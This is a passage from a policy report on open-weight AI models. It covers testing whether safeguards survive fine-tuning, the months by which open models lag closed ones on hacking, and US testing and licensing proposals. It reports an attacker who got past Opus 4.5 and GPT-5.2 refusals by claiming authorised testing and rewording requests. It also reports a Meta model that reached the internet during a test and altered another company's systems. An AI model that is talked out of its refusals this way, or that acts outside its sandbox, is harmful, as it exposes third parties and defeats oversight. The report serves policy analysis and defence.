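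The assumed budget should cover data, expertise and time as well as computing. Stating it in training steps is misleading, because extra steps cost little. The budget should also reflect the most capable person likely to attack the model and publish the result, since everyone else can then download the altered copy. A regulator might, for example, allow testers $250,000 and three months, enough for a dataset about as expensive as WMDP and plenty of computing. If such a dataset is already public, the testers should use it and spend the money on something else.

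The testers should be independent of the developer and choose their attacks without telling it in advance. Otherwise the developer can train the model to resist those attacks, and TAR's failures show that such resistance may prove little. The testers should vary the settings and try methods other than fine-tuning, such as compressing the model or merging it with another one. They should also judge the safeguard by their most successful attempt, because a real attacker needs only one success. O'Brien and colleagues instead reported the average of four fine-tuning attacks, which is reasonable for comparing defences.

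Few developers publish even a basic test of what their models can do once someone has removed the safeguards. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that leading developers of open models had tested this thoroughly. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported trying to fine-tune it for harm before release.

A safeguard should count as having failed if the model reaches a set level of dangerous ability after testers attack it. Refusal rates are a poor threshold because a model without dangerous knowledge can stay below that level without refusing any requests, and a model with such knowledge can refuse until someone alters it. The share of lost ability that testers restore is also a poor threshold, since restoring 90 percent of a weak model's knowledge may be harmless, while restoring 30 percent of a much stronger model's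 may not be. Testers should also give the model relevant documents and a search tool, since an attacker would, and check that the safeguard hasn't made the model much worse at ordinary work.

As with OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, a pass would show only that these testers failed, so the regulator should require a margin between the tested result and the danger threshold. It should also check whether equally capable unfiltered models are available. If restoring a filtered model's missing capability costs $50,000 but an equally capable unfiltered model is free, an attacker will take the free one, and the filter will protect the public only if other developers filter their models too.

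When a developer can't support its claim with tests like these, the regulator should assess the model as if the safeguard weren't there.

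## How far open models trail closed ones, and how to use the delay

Safeguards in open models are so easy to remove that much of the public's protection comes from the capability lag, the months by which open models have usually trailed closed ones in gaining dangerous abilities. During the lag, defenders can repair software and governments can prepare. A regulator needs to know how long the lag is and how much people can get done in it.

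### Measuring the lag

Analysts test an open model, find the earliest closed model that scored at least as high, and subtract the release dates:

Lag = release date of the open model − release date of the earliest closed model that matches it

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag for hacking in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest suit someone with a technical job and little security experience, and the hardest usually take a specialist with ten years' practice. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, a lag of a little over four months. In a simulated company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months. AISI therefore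 put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025.

Epoch AI measured general capability with an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. In October, Epoch applied the same idea to hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 was level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. CAISI (2026) found GLM-5.2 comparable to one closed model in general ability and to a later one in hacking.

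| Who measured | Open model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best available each day | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months (level with GPT-5.2) |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months (level with Opus 4.6) |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
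| UK AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the spread comes from the rule for calling two models level. Because benchmark scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated its index many times from resampled data. It then applied a rule generous to open models, counting one as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If Epoch had required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag would have been six months.

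The measured lag also depends on the test. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, so its estimate of the lag may be too low. In *Import AI 465*, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, similarly reads the longer lag on network attacks as a sign that open models can look strong on separate skills and still generalise less well. UK AISI is more cautious, because it had only a few simulated networks and couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. UK AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, which would make its own estimates of the lag slightly too high.

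The two estimates for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in mid-August, are harder to reconcile. CAISI's estimate of four months puts the model level with the frontier in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That fits Anthropic's claim that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview. Epoch's estimate of six or seven months doesn't, because it points to January or February, before the largest jump in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. Both estimates could be right if GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview at building exploits but trails it on longer attacks, as Irregular's tests suggested.

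All these figures compare release dates, but some developers release finished models sooner than others. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* estimates that Z.ai probably publishes a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months. If so, the technical gap between the companies is wider than the table implies. For defenders, release dates are still roughly the right dates to use, because a model kept inside a company doesn't help anyone else find flaws.

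It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. UK AISI's figures for hacking fell, but Epoch AI's figure for general capability rose slightly from the average lag of three months it reported in October 2025. Epoch AI's later result for GLM-5.3 is at the upper end of UK AISI's range. A regulator could reasonably plan on a lag of four to seven months for hacking but should not count on more.

### What a few months amount to

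A lag in months says little about the difference in ability unless one also knows how fast the frontier moves. Suppose that the length of task the best closed models can complete, measured by how long it would take a skilled person, doubles every four months:

Ratio of task lengths = 2^(lag in months ÷ 4)

A lag of four months means closed models can complete tasks twice as long as open models can. A lag of seven months makes the ratio 2^1.75, or about 3.4. If the best open model can complete a five-hour task, the best closed one can complete a task of ten to seventeen hours.

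By the same formula, a shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap, because the gap also depends on how fast task length doubles. If task length had been doubling only every seven months in 2025, the older lag of 6 to 10 months would have meant a ratio of 1.8 to 2.7. Open models could have cut their lag by three months and still have fallen further behind in capability.

Open models are also cheaper by the time they catch up. UK AISI found that, on the hacking tasks both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. For Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the figures were $12.50 and $0.28. A full-length attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model and $1.19 with DeepSeek's, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker with $1,000 could make 11 attempts with Claude or 840 with DeepSeek. The extra attempts help a lot if the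 model occasionally completes a difficult step, but not if it never can.

Open-model developers could shorten the lag by distilling stronger models or doing more post-training, as Z.ai did. The lag could also grow, since closed developers have more chips and can use their best unreleased models to build the next ones. UK AISI warned that its July figure did not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps of April 2026. If Alibaba keeps holding back its newest Qwen weights and DeepSeek applies its new rules strictly, the lag for publicly released models will grow even if Chinese companies remain as close to the frontier as before.

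People who can't rent a server face a further delay. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year. A well-funded group might get a given ability after four to seven months, and someone with a good home computer some months after that.

### A head start for defenders

Project Glasswing is the best-known attempt to use the delay. Through it, Anthropic gave defenders Mythos Preview, and the company says the project has found more than 10,000 flaws. OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak. The blogger jyn describes both as work with companies, foundations and governments to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers have equal tools.

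Someone still has to fix each flaw, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has given the clearest account of that work. *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, and that an early version of Mythos Preview led to 271 in Firefox 150. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from roughly 420 in the previous 14 months combined. At the old rate of about 30 a month, the 271 flaws would have taken nine months to fix, longer than any estimate of the lag, but at April's rate they would take less than three weeks.

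Mozilla is close to the best case because it employs security engineers and sends users updates automatically. Elsewhere, the backlog can be large. Z.ai and Chinese security teams found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity. Only 53 had become public when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. Developers usually keep a flaw secret until they have repaired it, so this may only mean that repairs had just begun. But Z.ai was about to publish a model that could presumably find many of the same flaws.

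Repairs also carry a risk, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. This used to take a while. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* notes that the 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft published the fix, and that 16 of 25 flaws in a 2020 analysis took attackers a month or more to exploit. Given 18 recent Firefox patches, Mythos Preview built eight working exploits. Open models can now do this too. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, after the fixes appeared in the public source code but before they reached users.

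Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that the company usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who update slowly. This protects them less if a model can work out the flaw from the fix. Software makers can respond by shipping fixes sooner after writing them, which may be practical for a browser. A hospital that has to test every update against its medical equipment has fewer options. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, argued in The Next Web that a hospital cannot adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

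Small firms and volunteers are the most likely to be left out of a programme that selects its members. Z.ai made this complaint when it launched GLM-5.3, arguing that a few closed providers should not control advanced defensive tools. It promised to audit selected open-source projects and give their developers access. OpenAI had announced a similar project, Patch the Planet, with the security firm Trail of Bits in June. In both cases, a company still chooses whom to help. A government could pay for repairs directly and ask Anthropic and OpenAI to publish how many of the flaws their partners find have been fixed, and how quickly.

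Vetting has one clear advantage over refusals, because a company that checks a customer's identity and employer can often tell whether their security testing is authorised, whereas a model can't tell from the request. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He told the models that his work was an authorised security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got around each by rewording the request.

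### Z.ai's eleven days

Z.ai tried to combine a head start with open release when it planned to give its security partners about two weeks with GLM-5.3, from 14 August, before it published the weights. Baptista and Chen of Reuters quoted Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. (Concordia helped Z.ai write its risk framework, so he is not a neutral observer.)

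Z.ai released the weights on 25 August, three days before the two weeks were up. Eleven days is enough to warn the maintainers of the most exposed software, but not to repair thousands of flaws or, at the current pace, to complete a full outside assessment. CAISI took 22 days to test GLM-5.2, and it published its assessment of GLM-5.3 more than three weeks after the model's release. If Z.ai had given CAISI and UK AISI the weights on the day of the announcement and waited a month, both could have reported before release.

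Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, but it could enforce this only on its own service, so the restriction protected the public for only as long as the delay lasted.

*GLM-5.3*, a September review of the release, describes the licence's one unusual condition. A company that sells access to models and has more than $10 billion in yearly revenue, counting its affiliates, must pass a Z.ai security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers. Anyone else can use, alter and resell the model almost without limits. The condition applies to the largest cloud companies, which already have security staff and check their customers, but not to the small hosts that an attacker would prefer. It also doesn't apply to GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller version with 321 billion weights. People had downloaded Flash 441,348 times by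 2 September, against 94,403 for the full model, and in Anthropic's demonstration Flash built a working exploit for about $20. The condition does very little for safety, though it may give Z.ai some leverage over American competitors.

### Opening models by tier or on a schedule

Özcan and colleagues propose making openness depend on demonstrated safety, with several tiers between a public download and none. Most models would stay open. If a model exceeded a danger threshold but was valuable to science, only credentialed researchers could download it. This would work like the UK Biobank, which gives approved scientists access to medical data and holds them to security rules. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them its weights. Government institutes would set the thresholds and test methods. Özcan's group accepts that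 some future models may be too dangerous for any of the open tiers.

The comparison with medical data is imperfect, because a single leaked copy of a model's weights can give everyone access. Suppose each approved recipient has a 1 in 200 chance of leaking the weights in a given year, through theft or carelessness. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 10 percent with 20 recipients and 63 percent with 200. Restricted downloads can therefore work for a few well-guarded laboratories, or for a few months before full release, but they won't keep weights private for years if many people have them. The sandbox is the better choice for a model that should stay restricted, though it takes money and staff to run and allows less freedom to alter the model.

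The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* argues that irregular American open releases lead developers to build on Chinese models, which they can rely on. The leading American laboratories want Congress to let them cooperate against theft and distillation without breaking antitrust law. The institute, a free-market think tank, suggests requiring laboratories that accept this protection to publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation.

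The institute admits that the models would have to be strong enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and different enough from the laboratories' current products not to give away valuable secrets. It thinks a narrow range of models could meet all three conditions. The lag shows how narrow that range is. If Chinese open models are four to seven months behind the American frontier, an American laboratory that opened its models after a year would usually be offering worse ones than people could already download. To compete, it would have to publish within a few months, while defenders were still repairing the flaws that the model could find.

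A model that only matches existing open ones adds little risk, and an American laboratory might test its model more thoroughly than competitors test theirs. The main danger is that a fixed release date puts pressure on the evaluators. The law would have to cancel the release if the model failed a test, and the evaluators would need to see the model well before the date.

### Preparing for the spread

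Helen Toner, a policy researcher at CSET, argued in 2025 that trying to stop dangerous AI abilities from spreading is mostly the wrong aim. Building a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year, so restrictions that depend on few people having it will eventually fail. She called the time between an ability first appearing at the frontier and becoming widely available an adaptation buffer, and wanted governments to use it to build defences. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) makes a related case and sorts measures by whether they help people avoid a harmful use, defend against it or recover from it. For hacking, examples of the three might be prosecuting criminals, patching software and keeping backups.

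In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of cyberattacks and called on organisations to act. Uren takes this to mean the agencies no longer think governments can keep strong hacking abilities away from criminals. He calls the attempt an "unwinnable battle" and wants governments to prepare for a world where anyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

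Preparation has a strong argument in its favour, which is that it works whatever model the attacker uses. A patched system resists an open model, a stolen closed one and a human expert. But it doesn't follow that restricting release is pointless, because a restriction can lengthen the buffer. The time for which people remain exposed is roughly:

Exposure = time needed to adapt − capability lag − any extra delay before release

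If a hospital needs 12 months to protect itself against a new level of hacking ability and open models trail closed ones by six months, the hospital is exposed for six months. Another three months of delay would halve that exposure, while Z.ai's eleven days would shorten it by 6 percent. As long as models keep improving at the same rate, the hospital will face the same exposure at each new level, so the lasting remedy is to reduce the time it needs to adapt.

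How much can be done in four to seven months varies widely. The times in the table are rough judgements, except where they come from the evidence above.

| Defence | Time needed | Is the lag long enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a browser that updates automatically | Weeks, at Mozilla's pace in April | Yes |
| Testing an open model in a government laboratory | About three weeks, for GLM-5.2 | Yes, if the laboratory gets the weights before release |
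| Repairing software that volunteers maintain | Months, and longer without paid help | Sometimes |
| Updating or replacing old equipment in hospitals and utilities | Often years | No |
| Making DNA suppliers screen their orders in most countries | Probably years | No, unless governments start well in advance |

An organisation that began work when the Five Eyes agencies issued their warning had about two months before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out. That was long enough to install overdue updates, make backups and require a second login step, which would stop many attacks, but not long enough to replace a hospital's scanners.

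DNA synthesis screening is the usual example for biology. An attacker who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence will probably have to order pieces of DNA from a company, which can compare the order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This stops an attack at a stage where the attacker needs physical DNA, which a model's advice can't replace. But some suppliers may not screen, a buyer can split an order among several suppliers, and a model might design a dangerous sequence that doesn't resemble any of the known ones. Suppliers can update their screening software within a few months, but bringing every supplier under the same rule takes legislation in many countries.

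A government that waits for a closed model to show clear danger in biology will therefore start too late. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave an earlier signal when they took extra precautions in 2025, which is already longer ago than any estimate of the lag. If that caution was justified, much of the time to prepare for biological risks has probably gone, and governments should require screening now.

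## Voluntary testing, mandatory testing or licensing in United States federal policy

A government that wants a few weeks to test a model before its public release can ask the developer for access, require access by law, or prohibit the release until an official approves it. US federal policy officially relies on voluntary access. Several bills in Congress would go further, and critics argue that the Trump administration has already gone further without a law.

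| | Voluntary testing | Mandatory testing | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | The developer agrees to take part | The model or company meets a legal definition | The same |
| Who tests | Government testers, with whatever access the developer grants | A public body or outside firm with a legal right of access | Any of these, but an official decides whether the results are good enough |
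| What follows a bad result | The developer decides what to do | The developer decides, unless the law adds a power to block | The developer may not release the model |
| What it means for open weights | It helps only if the developer waits for the results | It helps only if the law sets a waiting period before publication | The decision is final in practice, since revoking the licence would not bring the weights back |

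Mandatory testing becomes much like licensing once the tester can block a release. But if the agency misses its deadline, the developer may publish under mandatory testing but must wait under licensing. This difference matters most for open weights, because a mistaken release is permanent.

### The proposal of 2023

Licensing became a serious proposal in July 2023, when Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that future models that might threaten public safety would be hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a deployed model, and models spread quickly, including through open release. They wanted governments to develop safety standards, make developers register and report, and enforce the standards through licences or a regulator with powers to penalise.

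"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" suggested four minimum standards: a risk assessment before release, scrutiny by outside experts, a release decision based on the results, and monitoring afterwards. Only the first three work for open-weight models. Some of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which helps explain why opponents of licensing have suspected ever since that it suits large companies.

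### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump had planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity in May, but called off the ceremony. Several technology executives had reportedly objected, and Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it", according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). On 2 June he signed a narrower version, Executive Order 14409. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up two things:

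- A classified benchmark for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
- A voluntary framework. Developers can ask whether an unfinished model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the trusted partners who will get it early.

The order concerns only hacking. A model that hacked badly but could guide a novice through making a virus would not be covered.

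The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, which may be some time before its public release. CAISI needed 22 days to test GLM-5.2, so the period is long enough for a hacking assessment. But the wording fits only staged releases, such as Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3. A developer that publishes weights to everyone at once has no partner release from which to count back the 30 days.

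The order also rules out using this section to create any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* interprets this as the end of the idea of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves American drugs. It adds that a mandatory system would need the benchmark as its basis. That seems right, since regulators would need a way to tell when a model has become dangerous. Keeping the benchmark classified makes it hard for developers to train for the test, but it also prevents outsiders from checking where the threshold is or whether officials have moved it.

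### Voluntary in name only?

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether participating companies can share models with foreign governments. Sharing with foreign governments affects the quality of testing because UK AISI has done some of the best public work on hacking, including its joint test of Kimi K3 with CAISI.

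Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework works as a licence. Ten days after the order disclaimed any licensing, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. Conner concludes that the government now sets the standard, influences who gets a model early, and decides when everyone else does, all without authority from Congress.

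The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion on 26 June. Dean Ball, a senior fellow there and former White House AI adviser, co-wrote the proposal to regulate AI companies rather than models. He told Lawfare, a website on law and national security, that the executive branch lacks clear legal authority to vet models before release. The legal commentary site Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop any permit scheme without a plausible basis in statute.

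OpenAI could therefore have refused, at least formally, and one company's compliance doesn't amount to a licensing system. Conner's argument depends on whether refusing would have harmed OpenAI. The action against Anthropic gave OpenAI good reason to think it would, even if Commerce had a genuine security concern in that case.

An informal licence has drawbacks that a legal one can avoid. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out that officials can suspend a company's main product under criteria the public has never seen. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that an administration able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions unrelated to safety, including over what a model may output. Conner raises the possibility of officials secretly giving one political party early access to a model before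 an election. He does not claim this has happened, but under a secret framework nobody outside could rule it out.

Conner wants the government to keep the power to restrict a model, whether open or closed. He proposes that Congress grant this power temporarily, with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

### The exemption for open models

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) says the framework apparently doesn't cover open-weight models. The order doesn't require this exemption, since it defines covered models by their hacking ability, not by how the developer releases them.

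Because the framework is secret, outsiders can only infer the administration's reasons for the exemption. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes it partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. He thinks the campaign had a wider effect than intended, because it targeted a different proposal, for export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models. The exemption also fits the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, which encouraged open release. There may also be a practical reason. Officials can put pressure on an American company that sells access to its model, but they have little leverage over a Chinese laboratory that gives its model away.

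If Conner and MacCarthy are both right, OpenAI needed something like permission to launch GPT-5.6, even though it could have withdrawn the model the next day. But a company could have published the weights of an equally capable model without permission, and nobody could have undone that release.

MacCarthy uses Meta as an example of the problem. During a security test, a mistake by the testing firm, Irregular, let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet, and the model altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of a later version, Muse Spark 1.2. It would be odd to exempt the newer model from the tests because of that plan.

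Opponents reply that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users will remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove the safeguards from closed models, through distillation or fine-tuning. This answer is weak because the developer of a closed model can refuse a fine-tuning job or close an account. A better answer is that testers can remove the safeguards themselves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and measure what the model can do without them.

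MacCarthy accepts that tests need consequences, and he would ban open models that fail. The usual objection is that only law-abiding Americans would obey the ban. He replies that most people get models from platforms such as Hugging Face and run them on rented servers, and that American law can reach both. Enforcing the ban this way works for large models. GLM-5.3, for example, needs eight data-centre chips, and a criminal who can't rent them from an American company has to find a foreign one. Enforcement works much less well for models that run on a home computer, and hardly at all against a foreign state.

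### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

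Meta and Nvidia both publish open models, so the accord includes developers whose open releases the testing framework apparently leaves out. But the accord's three promises concern how a company governs itself, so a company could keep them all and still publish a model that an outside tester would have failed.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several bills to replace voluntary commitments with legal requirements. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes the American AI Security Act, which Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 18 September. *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* (Gladewater Mirror) covers a Republican bill on reporting AI incidents. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports on a bill that followed the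 Hugging Face break-in. In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating another bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes its terms, which Reuters obtained from aides and others.

| Proposal | What it covers | Who tests or reports | Power over a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (House, July) | Models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for bigger companies | The developer, a yearly auditor and, for the biggest companies, a licensed verifier | Fines, and court orders to comply with the reporting duties |
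| American AI Security Act (House, September) | The most powerful models | The NSA, with full access before release | Not reported |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (House) | Models that the Commerce Department designates by capability | The developer, within seven days of finding dangerous activity | Not reported |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House, July) | Risky models | Not reported | The government could shut down or restrict a model |
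| Senate draft (September) | Models with the most advanced capabilities | Still in dispute | The government could block a release, and the company could challenge this in federal court |

The American AI Security Act is the plainest example of mandatory testing, and it covers chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as hacking. The NSA is an obvious choice to test models' hacking abilities, but it would need help with biology. The Senate draft would also create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks.

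The incident bill covers stolen weights, a model's attempts to evade oversight, and newly discovered abilities to attack critical infrastructure. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, says companies' voluntary reports have proved insufficient and wants mandatory reporting with a power to investigate. For open-weight models, a reporting rule triggered by dangerous abilities is useful if the developer discovers them before publishing the weights, because afterwards the developer sees very little of what the model does.

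### The FRONTIER Act in detail

The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called the FRONTIER Act the strongest set of AI rules yet proposed at the federal level. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The text, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), divides developers of models above 10^26 operations into three tiers by their finances over the previous 36 months:

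- Every such developer must publish a report on a model when it releases it, including any assessment of catastrophic risk, and must report serious incidents within 72 hours.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending must also register with the Commerce Department, publish a risk framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year.
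- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending must also hire a verification organisation licensed by Commerce, which reports at least every six months on whether the company's precautions are adequate.

The bill explicitly covers open weights. It defines deployment to include letting others modify or copy a model, and it lists releasing weights as an example of a change that can require a new risk assessment. A company that first offered a model as a service, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, might have to report again when it published the weights. But the developer may publish the report "before, or concurrently with" the release. This is tolerable for a closed model, because a regulator alarmed by the report can still ask the company to withdraw the model. With an open model, the regulator might not see the report until the weights were already public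 and could not be recalled. Requiring the report 30 days before any publication of weights would fix this.

The bill also excludes from its definition of catastrophic risk any risk from information that people could get in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't excuse its model by saying that a rival's open model gives the same answers, which should limit baseline drift. The provision on weapons is less clear because it counts only help that is "not publicly available", and a developer could argue that anything a published model will explain is publicly available. Congress should resolve this ambiguity rather than leave it to the courts.

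The largest developers' precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody can estimate that risk to within a factor of ten, so the verifiers would have a lot of discretion.

The compute threshold is a bigger problem. According to published figures, the first stage of GLM-5's training used only about a fifteenth of the compute needed to reach it. GLM-5.3, the open model that has most worried American officials and companies, had much more post-training, but the bill would probably still not cover it. The bill lets the Commerce Department raise the threshold but not lower it to cover such models.

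### After the elections

None of these bills became law before the elections of November 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December. The Democrats won both houses, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors.

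Bills that haven't passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats will need at least four Republican votes.

Trump can then veto the bill. In his June order, he promised not to stifle AI with "overly burdensome regulation", so he would quite likely veto any licensing law. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes. The Democrats would therefore need the votes of 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

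With these numbers, measures that already have support in both parties are more likely to pass. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic representative from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that disclosure and outside audits appeal to large developers as well as safety advocates. A power to block releases would be harder to pass but is still possible, since Thune and Cruz were willing to negotiate over one. Congress could also attach testing rules to a bill the president wants to sign, as lawmakers are already trying to do by adding chip export controls to the annual defence bill.

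### Rules for the next generation

Some proposals would apply while a developer is still building a model, before it decides whether to publish the weights. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these steps, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

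Embedded evaluators would suit open models because they could remove a model's safeguards and fine-tune it for harm months before release, instead of running a few rushed tests in the final week. But they need the right to report their findings to a regulator, and the two companies that have promised to host them mostly sell closed models. The arrangement would do more for open weights if Meta, Nvidia and Z.ai also hosted evaluators.

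The effect of a slowdown on open models is less obvious. If only closed developers slow down, open models will lag less far behind closed ones, and defenders will get less warning of each new ability. But if open developers depend heavily on distilling closed models, they will slow down too. A slowdown would therefore protect the public more reliably if it covered both closed and open developers.

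Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, the day Trump signed his order. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September, and it has also called for safety cases before large training runs. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants and railways write safety cases, and a regulator checks them for flaws.

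A developer that releases a model's weights openly can't rely on monitoring, filters or withdrawal, so it has to show in its safety case that the model is safe even after determined people have retrained it. Nobody can show this before training starts, because nobody knows yet what the model will be able to do. An early safety case can only commit the developer to test the model during training, stop if the tests give specified results, and make a further safety case before it publishes the weights.

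### Capture, capacity and recall

Large companies know the most about frontier models, so they can easily shape the rules that bind them and burden their rivals. The FRONTIER Act uses spending and revenue tests to reduce the burden on small firms, but it lets the largest developers choose and pay their own verifiers. To keep the verifiers honest, the bill requires them to be independent of the AI industry. They can also lose their licence if models they approved turn out to have inadequate precautions, unless they had reported the problem and the developer ignored it. With open weights, that penalty would come after the damage was irreversible, so the verifier's independence matters even more than for closed models.

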